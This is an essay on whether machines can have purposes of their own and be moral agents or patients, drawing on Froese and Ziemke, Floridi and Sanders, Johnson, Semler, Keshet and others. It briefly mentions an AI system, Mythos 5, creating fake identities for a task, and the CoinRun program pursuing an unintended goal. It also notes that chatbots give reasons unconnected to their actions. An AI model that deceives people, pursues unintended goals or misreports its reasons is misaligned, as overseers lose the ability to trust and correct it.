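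Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, explain why the norms have to come from within. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who asked whether a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose. It can perceive and move, but Jonas thought that purposive action also needs a "center of concern" between the two. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A goal is a system's own only if success and failure matter to the system, and not just to its designer or an observer.
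2. They can matter to a system only if it has to keep acting in order to exist.
3. A robot exists whether or not it does anything. If its battery runs out, it is still the same robot.
4. So a robot's goals are not its own.

Froese and Ziemke use other robots to support the first step. One has two inputs, labelled hunger and thirst, that influence what it does. They say that talk of its desire to drink is at best a metaphor, because the inputs mean hunger and thirst only to the people who labelled them. Another robot moves about on a table without falling off. If its designer added a rule that it must keep to the left half, it would count as failing whenever it crossed the middle, but crossing would make no difference to the robot.

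Froese and Ziemke also think that self-production is not enough. By itself it yields only one crude norm, that whatever doesn't destroy the system is good. For some conditions to be better or worse than others, the system also needs what they call adaptivity, the ability to register that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive and to move away from them. A bacterium that does this has, in a very thin sense, a point of view from which sugar is food and a toxin is a threat. Froese and Ziemke suggest that the aboutness of human thought has its roots here. If they are right, the bacterium has a non-human intentionality that today's robots lack.

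Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, shares much of this view but is more cautious about bacteria and more firmly opposed to the idea that machines have purposes of their own. Jaeger argues that organisms have goals because they manufacture themselves, and that these goals require neither cognition nor intention. In Jaeger's view, an algorithm's goals always come from outside, even if it runs in a robot or training specifies them very indirectly, so it either acts on someone's behalf or does not act at all. The case of Mythos 5 creating fake identities is consistent with this view, because the identities served a task that people had set.

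The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is far from obvious. A woman who wants to finish a poem has a purpose that does nothing to keep her alive. Froese and Ziemke could answer that a being must have its own existence at stake before it can care about poems. But they admit in a footnote that their claim doesn't follow by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it allows.

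### A charger, a fading memory and a bee

A robot that heads for its charger when its battery is low can pass both tests of purpose. It changes course if someone moves the charger, and it stays where it is if its battery is sure to remain full. Froese and Ziemke would still deny that the goal is its own. The robot could sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for a year and be the same robot once recharged, whereas a bacterium that runs out of food breaks down.

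Bacterial spores weaken this contrast. A spore can lie dormant for years, with hardly any metabolism, and then start growing again. So the robot's ability to stop and restart can't be why it lacks purposes. A better candidate is that a factory made the robot's parts, whereas the bacterium made its own and will have to keep making them once it resumes growth.

Engineers could give a robot more of what the bacterium has. A robot that monitors its charge, temperature and wear, and slows down or seeks shade before any of them reaches a dangerous level, has something very like adaptivity. Froese and Ziemke would say that this isn't enough, because people chose the levels and the robot doesn't produce itself. But engineers could also give the robot memory that fades, so that its control program and everything it has learned survive only if it keeps rewriting them. If the power failed, they would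 be lost for good. A technician could load a new program into the same body, but the old controller would no longer exist.

This robot is a serious candidate by Froese and Ziemke's own standard, which requires only that a system generate its own identity "at some level of description". It keeps remaking the pattern that controls its chips, though it doesn't make the chips themselves. Jaeger would reject it because its software remains separate from its hardware, whereas in a cell the molecules that read the genes are themselves products of the genes. Others may feel that the example counts against the whole approach. A second robot with permanent memory could do exactly the same things for as long as the power lasted, and it is odd to think that engineers could give the first robot purposes of its own just by making its memory worse. A defender has to say that only the first robot has anything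 to lose, and that this fragility is what gives it purposes of its own.

The honeybee raises the opposite difficulty. A worker bee is alive and maintains itself, but it usually dies if it stings a mammal to defend the hive, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. Workers also normally leave no offspring. If an agent's norms come from its own conditions of existence, stinging a mammal violates the bee's norms. Yet defending the hive looks at least as much like a purpose as swimming towards sugar does.

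Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, meaning that organisms do it for the benefit of offspring, relatives or other members of their species. The worker bee's relatives in the hive do benefit when it stings, and natural selection can favour stinging for that reason. But this moves the source of the norm from the bee's present organisation to its ancestors' history. Froese and Ziemke consider it an advantage of their approach that whether something has purposes depends on what kind of system it is now, not on where it came from. On their approach, even a bacterium that lightning assembled by chance, like Swampman, would have purposes at once. If the bee's purpose comes from the process that shaped bees, it is harder to dismiss a robot's purpose on the grounds that it comes from the process that shaped the robot.

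Someone could instead treat the whole colony as the agent and the bee as a part of it, like the octopus's arm. The colony raises its own workers and defends its own boundary, and Froese and Ziemke report that the biologist Francisco Varela extended the idea of autonomy to social systems. On this view, however, a bee that feeds itself, finds its way home and avoids danger would stop being an agent when it stings.

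It seems more natural to say that self-maintenance makes the bee an agent, and that an agent can then have purposes that don't help it survive. This lets the theory account for the bee, but it also means that a purpose can be a system's own without arising from its needs. The robot with the fading memory might then have delivering parcels as a goal of its own, even though a company gave it that goal.

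### Where a goal comes from and whose it is

Dung holds that an account of agency should be neutral about origins, so that evolution, deliberate design or something else could produce an agent. The reasons are partly practical, since an account that excluded artificial agents from the start could not describe how one AI system differs from another. Dung allows that investigation might show that origins matter, so the argument leaves open the possibility that machines have purposes of their own but does not prove that they do.

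Ordinary life supports the same view. A girl may take up the violin only because her parents insist on it, and twenty years later music may be the thing she cares about most. The goal is then hers rather than her parents' because of the role it now plays in her life. She practises when nobody is making her, weighs music against her other aims, and could give it up.

The delivery robot resembles her only in part. If the company closed and nobody switched the robot off, it might go on taking parcels to empty offices, so the goal evidently operates in the robot and not just in the minds of its owners. But the robot can't consider whether the parcels are worth delivering. Dung's fifth dimension requires roughly that ability, to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. A bacterium lacks it too, so if owning a goal takes reflection, neither the robot nor the bacterium owns one, whether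 or not it maintains itself.

The first CoinRun program is a better case for machine purposes, because its goal differed from its designers'. They wanted it to get the coin, but it learned to head for the end of the level. Jaeger's claim that an algorithm's goals always come from outside is true of the rewards that people chose, but nobody chose this goal. Froese and Ziemke could reply that the program had nothing at stake, since it would be the same program whether or not it ever reached the end. That is a good reason to doubt that things can go well or badly for the program, but a much weaker reason to deny that it was heading for the end of the level, since it ran straight past the coin to get there.

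## How much intentionality moral agency requires

A program that runs past a coin to reach the end of a video game level may be pursuing a goal, but few people would say it does anything right or wrong. The fourth premise of the argument from sensing to moral agency is that intentionality in an artificial sense is enough for some moral attribution. Whether this is true depends on whether the attribution is that a machine is the source of a bad action, that it deserves blame for the action, or that people owe it something, such as not harming it. Philosophers require very different kinds of intentionality for these claims, and some require none for the first.

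### A dose limit as a moral threshold

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call their approach "mind-less morality". A system must first be an agent by their three criteria, which concern how its states and rules change. They then set a threshold on some of its observables, preferably numerical ones. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any action violates it. The agent's beliefs, purposes and freedom don't affect this judgment.

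Suppose a ward robot gives patients a painkiller and learns from their reactions when to offer it. No patient may receive more than 40 milligrams in any 24 hours. If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the doses a patient has had in the past 24 hours, including the one the robot is about to give, the threshold is

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … ≤ 40 mg.

The robot gives a patient 10 milligrams at 6 a.m., noon, 6 p.m. and midnight, for a total of 40 milligrams. At 3 a.m. the patient wakes in pain and asks for more. A fifth dose would bring the total to 50, so a robot that gave it would be evil by definition. If the robot waits until just after 6 a.m., the first dose no longer counts, and the new dose brings the total to 40.

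This standard is severe because one violation outweighs any number of correct doses. A robot that breaks the limit on average once in 10,000 doses has about a 37% chance of still counting as good after 10,000 doses (0.9999^10,000), and less than one chance in 20,000 after 100,000. A hospital would want to know how often the robot gives overdoses and how large they are, which the verdict "evil" doesn't specify. Floridi and Sanders could instead set the threshold on the error rate.

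A robot that has jammed and gives no doses stays within the maximum, so the hospital also needs a minimum. The verdict also depends on the choice of observables. If a nurse had given the patient 10 milligrams by hand at 9 p.m., the robot's midnight dose would have brought the total to 50. The robot would then be evil if the observables included the nurse's doses and good if they included only its own, even though it acted the same way. The people who set the limit decided that more than 40 milligrams was bad, so the robot needs no state that is about patients or harm to be good or evil.

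*A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020) quotes a passage in which Floridi and Sanders say that we can stop looking for a responsible individual, because the source of an evil is sometimes not a person or a group. Floridi and Sanders don't blame the machine, but they hold that people can correct it, for example by reprogramming it. It is fair to ask what "evil" adds to "dangerous" here. Behdadi and Munthe see an advantage in treating such harm as more than a misfortune or a technical error.

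But a hospital can also repair a faulty infusion pump without finding a culprit, and nobody calls the pump evil. Floridi and Sanders can answer that an ordinary pump isn't an agent, because it doesn't change its own rules. This difference affects the repair, since a technician replaces a part in the pump but has to retrain a robot that has learned a bad rule. It is less obvious that the difference matters morally. In any case, the fourth premise is true of this attribution only in a rather trivial way, because the robot would be a source of evil with or without intentionality.

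### What an observer can check

Critics object that a moral agent must have intentional states. Floridi and Sanders reply, as they do about agency in general, that the test should depend on what observers can see, because access to a mind would require a "God's eye perspective" or some inner intuition.

One can accept the difficulty without accepting their conclusion. Behdadi and Munthe describe a proposal by Johansson (2010), who keeps mental states in the definition of a moral agent but recommends treating anything that shows the usual outward signs as if it had them. The signs can then be evidence of a mental state without being that state, just as a fever is evidence of an infection. Behdadi and Munthe add an ethical argument for this policy, that wrongly excluding a real moral agent would be worse than wrongly including something else. This is plausible if the machine itself might suffer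 from the exclusion, but less so if treating the ward robot as a moral agent makes the staff less careful about checking its doses.

Johnson instead replies that observers may describe a computer at many levels of abstraction, but a level that leaves out the people who design and use the computer is irrelevant to whether it is a moral agent. On this view, the ward robot's overdose would be part of something that the robot, its designers and the hospital did together.

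### Whose intentions a machine carries

Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral. In one example, a soldier lays a landmine, and many years later a child steps on it and dies. No one helps the mine explode, and no one intended to kill that child. But Johnson doesn't equate the mine with a natural object, because its designers made it respond to pressure and soldiers chose where to put it. It has intentionality in the sense that people have set it up to turn a certain input into a certain output.

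Johnson says the same of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns the most efficient way in. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but Johnson holds that it still learns as they programmed it to learn. The case against blaming such a program itself can be set out in five steps:

1. Blame requires an action, and an action requires an "intending to act".
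2. An intending to act arises from the agent's freedom.
3. A computer's intentionality comes from its designers, and its users activate it.
4. Even if some computers are non-deterministic, we can't know that they are free in the way people are.
5. So a computer is not, by itself, a moral agent.

Johnson supports the second step with a story about two men, John and Jack. Both believe that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her, and have a gun at hand. Only John shoots her. Since the men have the same beliefs and desires, Johnson explains the difference by saying that John freely formed an intention to act. Johnson admits that this is "somewhat mysterious" but thinks morality would be incoherent without it.

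Behdadi and Munthe reply that this assumes a kind of freedom that determinism would rule out, which is controversial even for people, and that engineers might build the mysterious element into a machine. Also, if nothing about John explains why he shot and Jack didn't, the difference could just as well be due to chance, which is a poor reason to blame John. The fourth step is too weak to support Johnson's conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents, because being unable to tell whether a machine's non-determinism resembles ours doesn't show that it differs.

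John Sullins rejects the third step, or at least what Johnson draws from it. According to Behdadi and Munthe, Sullins suggested in 2006 that we view machines as we view dogs that people breed, train and use for particular tasks. A guide dog owes its skills to its trainers, but the dog itself still does the stopping at the kerb. Behdadi and Munthe also cite Sullins, among others, for the argument that if being designed and programmed prevents a machine from being the source of its actions, people can't be the source of theirs. Powers, also cited for this argument, compares a child's DNA to software and hardware, and upbringing to further instructions from outside. Engineers might also leave much of the design to evolution. The thesis *Artificial Moral Agency* discusses evolving artificial organisms that respond to moral reasons.

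Johnson and Sullins therefore disagree about whether a purpose that came from someone else can become an agent's own. Sullins seems to be right that it can, as it does for the girl whose parents made her take up the violin. But the comparison with dogs gives little reason to think that artificial agents can deserve blame. People train, scold and praise dogs, yet few would say that a dog that steals food deserves blame as a burglar does. Himma counts dogs as agents but denies that they can deliberate on reasons.

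### Whether blame requires feeling

For Himma, what disqualifies an unconscious machine is that it experiences nothing, and not that someone made it:

1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour.
2. Accountability requires the capacity to choose freely and the capacity to know right from wrong.
3. Each of these capacities presupposes consciousness.
4. So only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

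To choose freely, one must at least directly cause one's behaviour, so a man isn't accountable for an uncontrollable rage if someone induced it by injecting him with a drug. Knowing right from wrong requires concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic moral principles, and the ability to see which facts make a principle relevant and to apply it in clear cases. Himma acknowledges that none of these requirements explicitly mentions consciousness. The argument for the third premise is that praise, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as pride and shame. Himma doesn't rule out machines ever being moral agents, and Behdadi and Munthe report that Himma thinks sufficiently sophisticated ones could be conscious.

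Carissa Véliz (2021) supports the same premise by comparing algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that function exactly like people but have no experiences. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, quotes Véliz as saying that moral agents have to "feel the pull" of moral reasons. They need some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though they needn't have felt every kind of pain. This sense motivates them to avoid an action when they imagine the pain it might cause.

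Semler imagines a team that can give a robot every capacity except consciousness, and asks what it would lack that moral agency requires. Consciousness here means felt experience. Semler accepts that a moral agent's mental states must be available to its memory and reasoning. The discussion covers four capacities:

- **Action.** Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on the belief by taking her passport to Zurich, but having the belief doesn't feel like anything. Semler argues that desires and intentions can also lack any feeling, as when someone wants a marker to write on a whiteboard.
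- **Moral concepts.** The robot wouldn't know what pain feels like. It could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and that pain changes how people act. We use this third-person concept of pain when we think about other people's.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** Aleks can take a quick way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that injures no one. He has to notice the injury, treat it as a reason against the quick way and let that reason guide his choice. He would also have to choose differently if the relevant facts were different.
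- **Moral understanding.** Semler uses an account by Hills, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion about a similar case. All of these are abilities to reason.

Two versions of the ward robot could both refuse the fifth dose, one because 50 is greater than 40 and the other because so much of the drug could stop the patient breathing. The second robot would give the dose if a doctor had good grounds for raising the limit, and it could explain why that made a difference. Both robots respect the threshold, but only the second also responds to reasons, so only the second is a candidate for moral agency on Semler's account.

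Semler's examples are people who have experiences, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument. Kaitlyn's belief may not feel like anything, but she does have feelings. Semler argues that understanding doesn't require the relevant experience, since we understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like. Véliz could answer that we know from our own pain what kind of thing suffering is. Semler replies that understanding doesn't come from such extrapolation, since a person who has been sad doesn't thereby understand depression. That seems true, but it doesn't follow that someone who had never felt bad in any way would understand depression just as well. Semler concedes that the claim about a wholly unconscious agent is partly speculative and that the argument may only shift the burden of proof.

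The behaviour of psychopaths can't by itself show whether moral agency requires shared feeling. Many psychopaths can represent what other people feel without sharing the feeling, and Aaltola takes their behaviour to show that moral agency requires sharing it. Semler offers two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who act badly, or other defects in how they govern themselves may make them less responsive to reasons.

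Himma and Véliz therefore disagree with Semler about the third premise, specifically about whether someone who has never felt anything bad can know that pain is bad and be moved by that. Himma's remark about shame is a separate point. Semler agrees that praising an unconscious agent to make it happy would be inappropriate, but thinks the agent could still be praiseworthy.

This sounds odd, because it suggests an agent can deserve a response that no one has reason to give. But blaming someone usually involves more than trying to make them feel bad. It can mean demanding an explanation, expecting amends or withdrawing trust. Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows it acted wrongly, can say why, and offers to compensate the victim. Only the responses that depend on its feelings would be pointless. Philosophers who put emotions at the centre of responsibility will think those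 responses are the ones that matter, and Semler accepts that the argument won't convince them.

### Sampling and commitment

Keshet argues that language models in particular can't be morally responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
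4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to take actions as their own.
5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

Unlike Johnson, Keshet doesn't think free will depends on indeterminism. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. Suppose that when someone asks a model whether to keep a promise, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. In 1,000 runs, it will answer "yes" about 700 times. If its developers make it always take the most likely word, it will answer "yes" every time. Keshet says the model hasn't chosen in either case, because randomness doesn't make it the author of its answer.

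This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to give a machine Johnson's kind of freedom by adding a random number generator. But it shows only that sampling doesn't make something a choice. A system that samples might still choose, just as a manager who tosses a coin between two equally good candidates has still decided whom to hire. Some models produce several lines of reasoning and select among them, but Keshet holds that they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, without recognising reasons as reasons.

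Keshet illustrates the lack of commitment with a model that says in one context that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and cannot reconcile the two answers. This is a fair complaint about separate conversations with no shared memory. But a user could show both answers to an agent that keeps notes and ask which it stands by. The agent might withdraw one and act on the other a week later, even if that made its task harder. Keshet would presumably call this a simulation of commitment, because the commitment would mean nothing to the system. The argument would then depend entirely on intrinsic intentionality, and no amount of consistent behaviour would count against it.

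Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, agree with Keshet about current systems but are more open about future ones. They argue that today's systems aren't agents at all because they pursue objectives set by people and can't critically revise their values. They also compare these systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. That comparison can also count against their view, since such people are still agents and others often hold them responsible. The difference has to be the machines' supposed inability to revise their values.

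Formosa and colleagues develop a classification by Moor with examples of possible moral agents. The first is a toaster that burns someone's hand. The second is a toaster with a warning light, added because its designers wanted to prevent burns. The third, an imaginary toaster, turns on the light because it has deliberated and concluded that it has an obligation to warn people. They think even this toaster does too little to be a moral agent, because a moral agent must be able to deal with a wide range of new situations. A future system might do so by learning and using ethical principles to filter what it learns. They say it might then have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness, though they admit that it might only appear to deliberate.

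Formosa and colleagues therefore disagree with Keshet over the second premise. They think that weighing moral considerations well across many new cases might be enough for limited moral agency, while Keshet thinks the considerations must also mean something to whoever weighs them. Neither view gives the argument from sensing much support, because a ward robot that merely learns when patients want painkillers doesn't weigh moral considerations.

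### What people might owe a machine

Something can be a moral patient, meaning that others can wrong it, without being morally responsible for what it does. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that takes food from campers. The bear deserves no blame for stealing, but it would be wrong to torture it for fun.

Nye and Yoldas, in *Artificial Moral Patients*, ask what a machine would need in order to be a patient of this kind. Their answer is a chain of necessary conditions:

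1. We can have duties to help something and not to harm it only if it has mental states.
2. Something has mental states only if it has original intentionality, so that its states can be really mistaken or really unfulfilled.
3. It has original intentionality only if its representations and goals can combine flexibly with a wide variety of others.

Nye and Yoldas apply the second condition to feelings as well as beliefs. Pain felt in a missing leg represents a disturbance in that leg, and an itch seems to include an urge to scratch. For the third condition, they compare a person playing chess with a chess program. The person's idea of moving a piece draws on ideas of movement that are also useful for rearranging a room, while the program's states combine only with other chess-related states. They conclude that the program's states are about pieces and winning only because of our purposes.

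To say what gives a state its content, they adopt J. T. Whyte's success semantics, which has three parts:

- **Representations.** A state represents that *P* if it is disposed to combine with the system's goals to cause behaviour that would achieve those goals if *P* were true. Mary's state represents that there is a desk in her room if, for example, it combines with her goal of having exactly one desk to make her turn down another.
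- **Goals.** A state is a goal that *O* if it is disposed to combine with the system's representations to cause behaviour that would bring about *O* if those representations were accurate.
- **Basic goals.** The first two definitions depend on each other, so some goals need an independent definition. A state is a basic goal that *O* if getting *O* makes the state go away and also strengthens the tendency to do whatever led to *O*. Tasting cherries does both to a craving for cherries. A blow to the stomach may end the craving too, but it doesn't make anyone seek another blow.

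Some existing machines satisfy part of this account. If a robot learns how to reach its charger, charging ends its low-battery state and strengthens the behaviour that got it there, so the robot seems to have a basic goal. But it has few other goals or representations to combine it with. A general-purpose language model, by contrast, can use information about desks to plan a room, write a story or direct a robot. But if its parameters are fixed during use, success doesn't strengthen its tendency to do anything, though notes that it saves for later might make up for this.

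In 2021, Nye and Yoldas thought it overwhelmingly unlikely that any existing AI system was a moral patient, because those systems could perform only a narrow range of tasks. That reason no longer applies to general-purpose models. They predicted that the risk of creating artificial moral patients would be greatest with exploratory robots and personal assistants, and they advised against creating such patients for now, given how badly people treat animals. They propose only necessary conditions for being a moral patient, so a model that met all of them might still not be one.

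The third condition may also be too strict. We can imagine an animal that feels only one kind of pain and can do nothing about it except pull away. If the animal really feels pain, it seems wrong to inflict that pain for fun, however little else the animal can think or want. Nye and Yoldas would have to say that such an inflexible creature doesn't feel pain at all. Their case depends on the claim that intentionality is central to every feeling, which they defend but consider less obvious than the same claim about beliefs.

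### An agent that nobody can wrong

Most philosophers assume that anything that can do wrong can also be wronged. Floridi and Sanders called the idea of a moral agent that isn't also a moral patient "utterly unrealistic", because it would have to act on the world without the world being able to affect it. The world can affect any ordinary robot through its sensors. But something the world can affect isn't necessarily something that can be wronged, since light affects a robot's camera without doing the robot any good or harm.

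Formosa and colleagues think that artificial moral agents might be agents without being moral patients. In their view, a patient must be able to consciously register that its interests have been promoted or frustrated. Their imagined "Vulcan", who feels neither pleasure nor pain, would qualify because it is still conscious that its interests have suffered. A machine that deliberated morally without being conscious would not qualify, so nobody could wrong it, even though it could do wrong itself. Semler mentions the same possibility, if patients must be conscious.

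Whether they do depends partly on what can be good or bad for someone. Nye and Yoldas distinguish three kinds of theory, which have different implications for an unconscious agent that has desires:

| Theory of well-being | What is good for someone in itself | Could the unconscious agent be a patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Experientialist | Certain conscious experiences | No |
| Motivation fulfilment | Getting what one wants for its own sake | Possibly |
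| Objective list | Things such as knowledge and achievement, which have mental states as parts | Possibly, if some of them require no experience |

This makes it hard to combine Semler's argument with the view of Formosa and colleagues. Semler argues that desires don't have to involve feeling. Suppose a ward robot has an unfelt desire, for its own sake, that its patients recover, and someone sabotages its work. On the motivation fulfilment theory, the sabotage makes the robot worse off. Many people will find that hard to believe and will say that a desire matters to its owner's well-being only if the owner is conscious. They may be right, but they need to explain why an unconscious agent's desire can help to make an action blameworthy when frustrating that desire harms nobody.

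### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the search for conditions of moral agency has reached a dead end. They find that participants in this debate often mean different things by "moral agent", so the participants disagree less than they suppose and give little guidance about what to do with actual machines. Behdadi and Munthe propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally involve moral agents. They say we could discuss this without using the term "moral agent".

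A hospital could then decide separately whether to include its ward robot's mistakes in incident reviews, whether to ask it for reasons when it withholds a drug, and whether to allow it to refuse a doctor's order. As the robot learned, the hospital could include it in more of these practices, much as adults gradually expect more of a growing child. Behdadi and Munthe say that such decisions should take into account the value of the machine's task and the harm it might do to others.

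Questions about consciousness, rationality and independence still arise once anyone asks what a practice is for. Asking the robot for its reasons is of little use unless its answers reflect what actually led it to withhold the drug, and punishing it to make it feel remorse is pointless if it can't feel anything. Behdadi and Munthe can accept this, because they expect these questions to come up again in the discussion of particular practices. Consciousness might matter a great deal for punishment but hardly at all for an incident review. Their proposal therefore improves on a single test for every purpose, but it means looking for several sets of conditions instead of one.

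Any criterion for who can be held to account may either exclude some people who belong or include machines that don't. If a hospital held people to account for mistakes only if they could feel shame, a surgeon incapable of shame would escape. If it held to account anyone who could produce a reason, it would have to include a chatbot whose stated reasons had nothing to do with what it did.

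## Artificial learning, and who answers for a machine that changes its own rules

If a ward robot harms a patient, the patient's family will want someone to answer for it, whatever reasons the robot can give. If the robot has changed its own rules since it left the factory, its designers may say they never wrote the rule that caused the harm. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf considered whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. They concluded that it could not.

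### What the designer can see

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf take the idea of levels of abstraction from Floridi and Sanders but use it to show how computers differ from human moral agents. At the user's level, which they call LoA1, an observer sees what the agent does. At the designer's level, LoA2, the observer also sees the table that controls it, a list of what the agent does in each situation. They distinguish three kinds of table:

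- **Unmodifiable:** the agent keeps the same rules for as long as it runs.
- **Modifiable:** the agent can change some of its rules.
- **Fully modifiable:** the agent can change all of them.

They argue, against Floridi and Sanders, that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent, because at the designer's level the table distinguishes it from a human being. Its designer therefore bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They also argue that a designer keeps "strong moral responsibility" even for an agent that has a fully modifiable table, can learn in an artificial sense, and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

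Floridi and Sanders could accept that a fixed agent isn't adaptable at the designer's level, since they say the same of Menace when an observer can see the beads. They would add that other levels are just as legitimate. But we have good reason to prefer the designer's level when deciding who should answer for a harm. The designer could have changed the table whether or not the user knew about it, just as what a mechanic ought to have done doesn't depend on whether the passenger understands brakes. A company also couldn't escape responsibility by hiding or publishing its code, because neither would change who wrote the rules.

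### A door with eight rules

Suppose an office has a side door with three on-off sensors, which detect whether someone is standing at the door, whether a staff badge is nearby and whether the fire alarm is ringing. The sensors give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 situations, so the table has eight rows. The door can open or stay shut.

| Person | Badge | Alarm | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Shut |
| No | Yes | No | Shut |
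| Yes | No | No | Shut |
| Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| No | No | Yes | Open |
| No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |

A table with eight rows and two possible actions for each row can be filled in 2^8 = 256 ways. A door whose table can't be modified always uses the same one.

A second version has a button that a guard can press when the door does the wrong thing, which makes the door reverse its action for that situation. The designer lets the button change only the second, third and fourth rows, so the door can end up with any of 2^3 = 8 tables. The designer can print all eight and see that the door opens during an alarm in every one, because the button can't change the alarm rows.

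In a third version, the button works on every row, so the door can reach all 256 tables. A table is safe in a fire only if the door opens in all four rows where the alarm is ringing. The other four rows can contain anything, so 2^4 = 16 tables are safe and the other 240 are not.

During a fire drill, a visitor without a badge walks up to the door and it opens. The guard, who has orders to send visitors to the main exit, presses the button. Three weeks later, in a real fire, the door stays shut in front of another visitor and traps her. Nobody wrote the rule that kept it shut. The designer had never seen it, and the guard was thinking only of the drill.

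Yet the designer can't say that nobody could have known. Before the door left the factory, the designer could have counted the 240 dangerous tables and excluded them all by protecting four rows. This may be the best argument that designers keep strong responsibility, because they need only have known that a machine could reach a dangerous table and that they could prevent it, not which table it would reach.

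A designer might answer that guards rarely press buttons during alarms. That would be an ordinary argument about care, which depends on how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, and how hard it is to prevent. Protecting four rows takes almost no effort. The guard and the building's owner may share some of the blame, and the word "strong", used instead of the first claim's "full", allows for that.

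### Learning and intentionality with a star

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf write "learning\*" and "intentionality\*" for the artificial counterparts of human learning and intentionality. The star lets them discuss a machine that learns in some sense without claiming it learns as people do.

For the door, learning\* is the change in the table after the guard presses the button. A new human guard who got the same correction would know that a drill isn't a fire. She could ask why visitors had to use the main exit, and she would apply the lesson to a visitor who had borrowed a badge. The door changes one row and still opens for that visitor. A neural network would probably extend the correction to similar cases, which makes its learning\* more like hers, but it might also extend it to real fires.

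Someone who watched the door turn visitors away for a month might say that it was trying to keep them out. The designer sees rows and a button. The term "intentionality\*" allows the first description but leaves open whether the door has a purpose, or even whether any of its states are about visitors. Those are separate questions with or without the star, and blaming the door for a deliberate wrong would require it to have a purpose.

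One of Floridi and Sanders's conditions is interactivity, which means that the agent and its environment can act on each other. All three kinds of agent can respond to their environment. The fixed door reacts to a badge as promptly as the others do, yet on the first claim it is still not a moral agent, so responding can't be enough for moral agency. If the table is modifiable, the environment can rewrite a row, as the guard's button does, as well as select one, as a badge does. Learning\* is thus a further kind of response to the environment, and on the second claim even an unlimited capacity for it does not release the designer from responsibility.

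As people learn, others usually become less responsible for what they do. Parents answer for much of what their child does at five but very little of what she does at thirty. One reason to treat designers differently is that the door's designer chose its senses and decided which of its habits nobody could ever change, while parents don't make these choices for a child. But this reason weakens with time. If three successive owners have corrected the door for twenty years and ignored the designer's warnings about the alarm rows, they have had far more control over its present table than the designer has. Holding the designer strongly responsible then looks too strict, unless this means only that the designer is responsible for having left those rows open.

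The redescription that turned Menace into a non-agent also applies to the third door. An engineer could replace the door's changing table with a fixed one of 256 × 8 × 2 = 4,096 rows, one for each combination of current table, sensor readings and button position. Each row would give an action and the next table. This threatens the first claim, which denies moral agency to anything with a fixed table, because it would make every learning program a fixed agent. It doesn't threaten the claim about designers' responsibility, since a designer who can write the 4,096 rows is, if anything, more responsible.

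Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that artificial agents can't be responsible at all because designed agents, like manipulated people, lack the control over their actions that responsibility requires. *Designing responsible agents* (2025) replies that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, and compares them with the "design cases" in the literature on free will. In Alfred Mele's well-known design case, a goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will perform a particular deed thirty years later. He grows up able to reflect on his reasons like anyone else, and philosophers disagree about whether he is responsible for the deed.

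If he is, being designed does not excuse a sufficiently capable machine. But the goddess could still be responsible too. When someone hires a burglar, both are responsible for the burglary, and neither one's guilt reduces the other's. So a machine that could answer for its own actions would not automatically reduce its designer's responsibility.

### Rules that nobody can read

The door's designer can read its current table row by row and can also list every table it might reach. As sensors are added, listing every possible table becomes impossible before reading the current one does. Ten on-off sensors give a table of 1,024 rows, which a computer can read in an instant, but there are about 10^308 possible tables. With 100 sensors, even one table has about 10^30 rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years to read it.

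For a language model, each possible text is a row in the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token texts, and most web pages are far longer. Developers have the model's parameters rather than a list of the rows. A computer can use the parameters to work out the response to any one text, but no single parameter is the rule for filling in forms.

They can test a sample instead. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time. A model that failed 0.3% of the time would pass them all only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A failure rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 failures in a million uses, and the calculation applies only if the later tasks are like the ones in the test.

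The classification of tables has a gap. It treats a language model whose parameters stay fixed during use as an unmodifiable agent, which makes the designer fully responsible for its behaviour. That verdict is easy to accept for the door, partly because its designer wrote the table and can read it, but the model's table was produced by training, and nobody has read more than a tiny part of it. A machine can therefore surprise its makers even if its rules never change after release.

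Developers can still do something like protecting the four alarm rows. If a model's browser blocks form submissions, the model can't submit a form through it, whatever it produces. Telling the model not to submit forms protects much less, because the instruction is more text for the model to respond to, and its response is another row that nobody has read.

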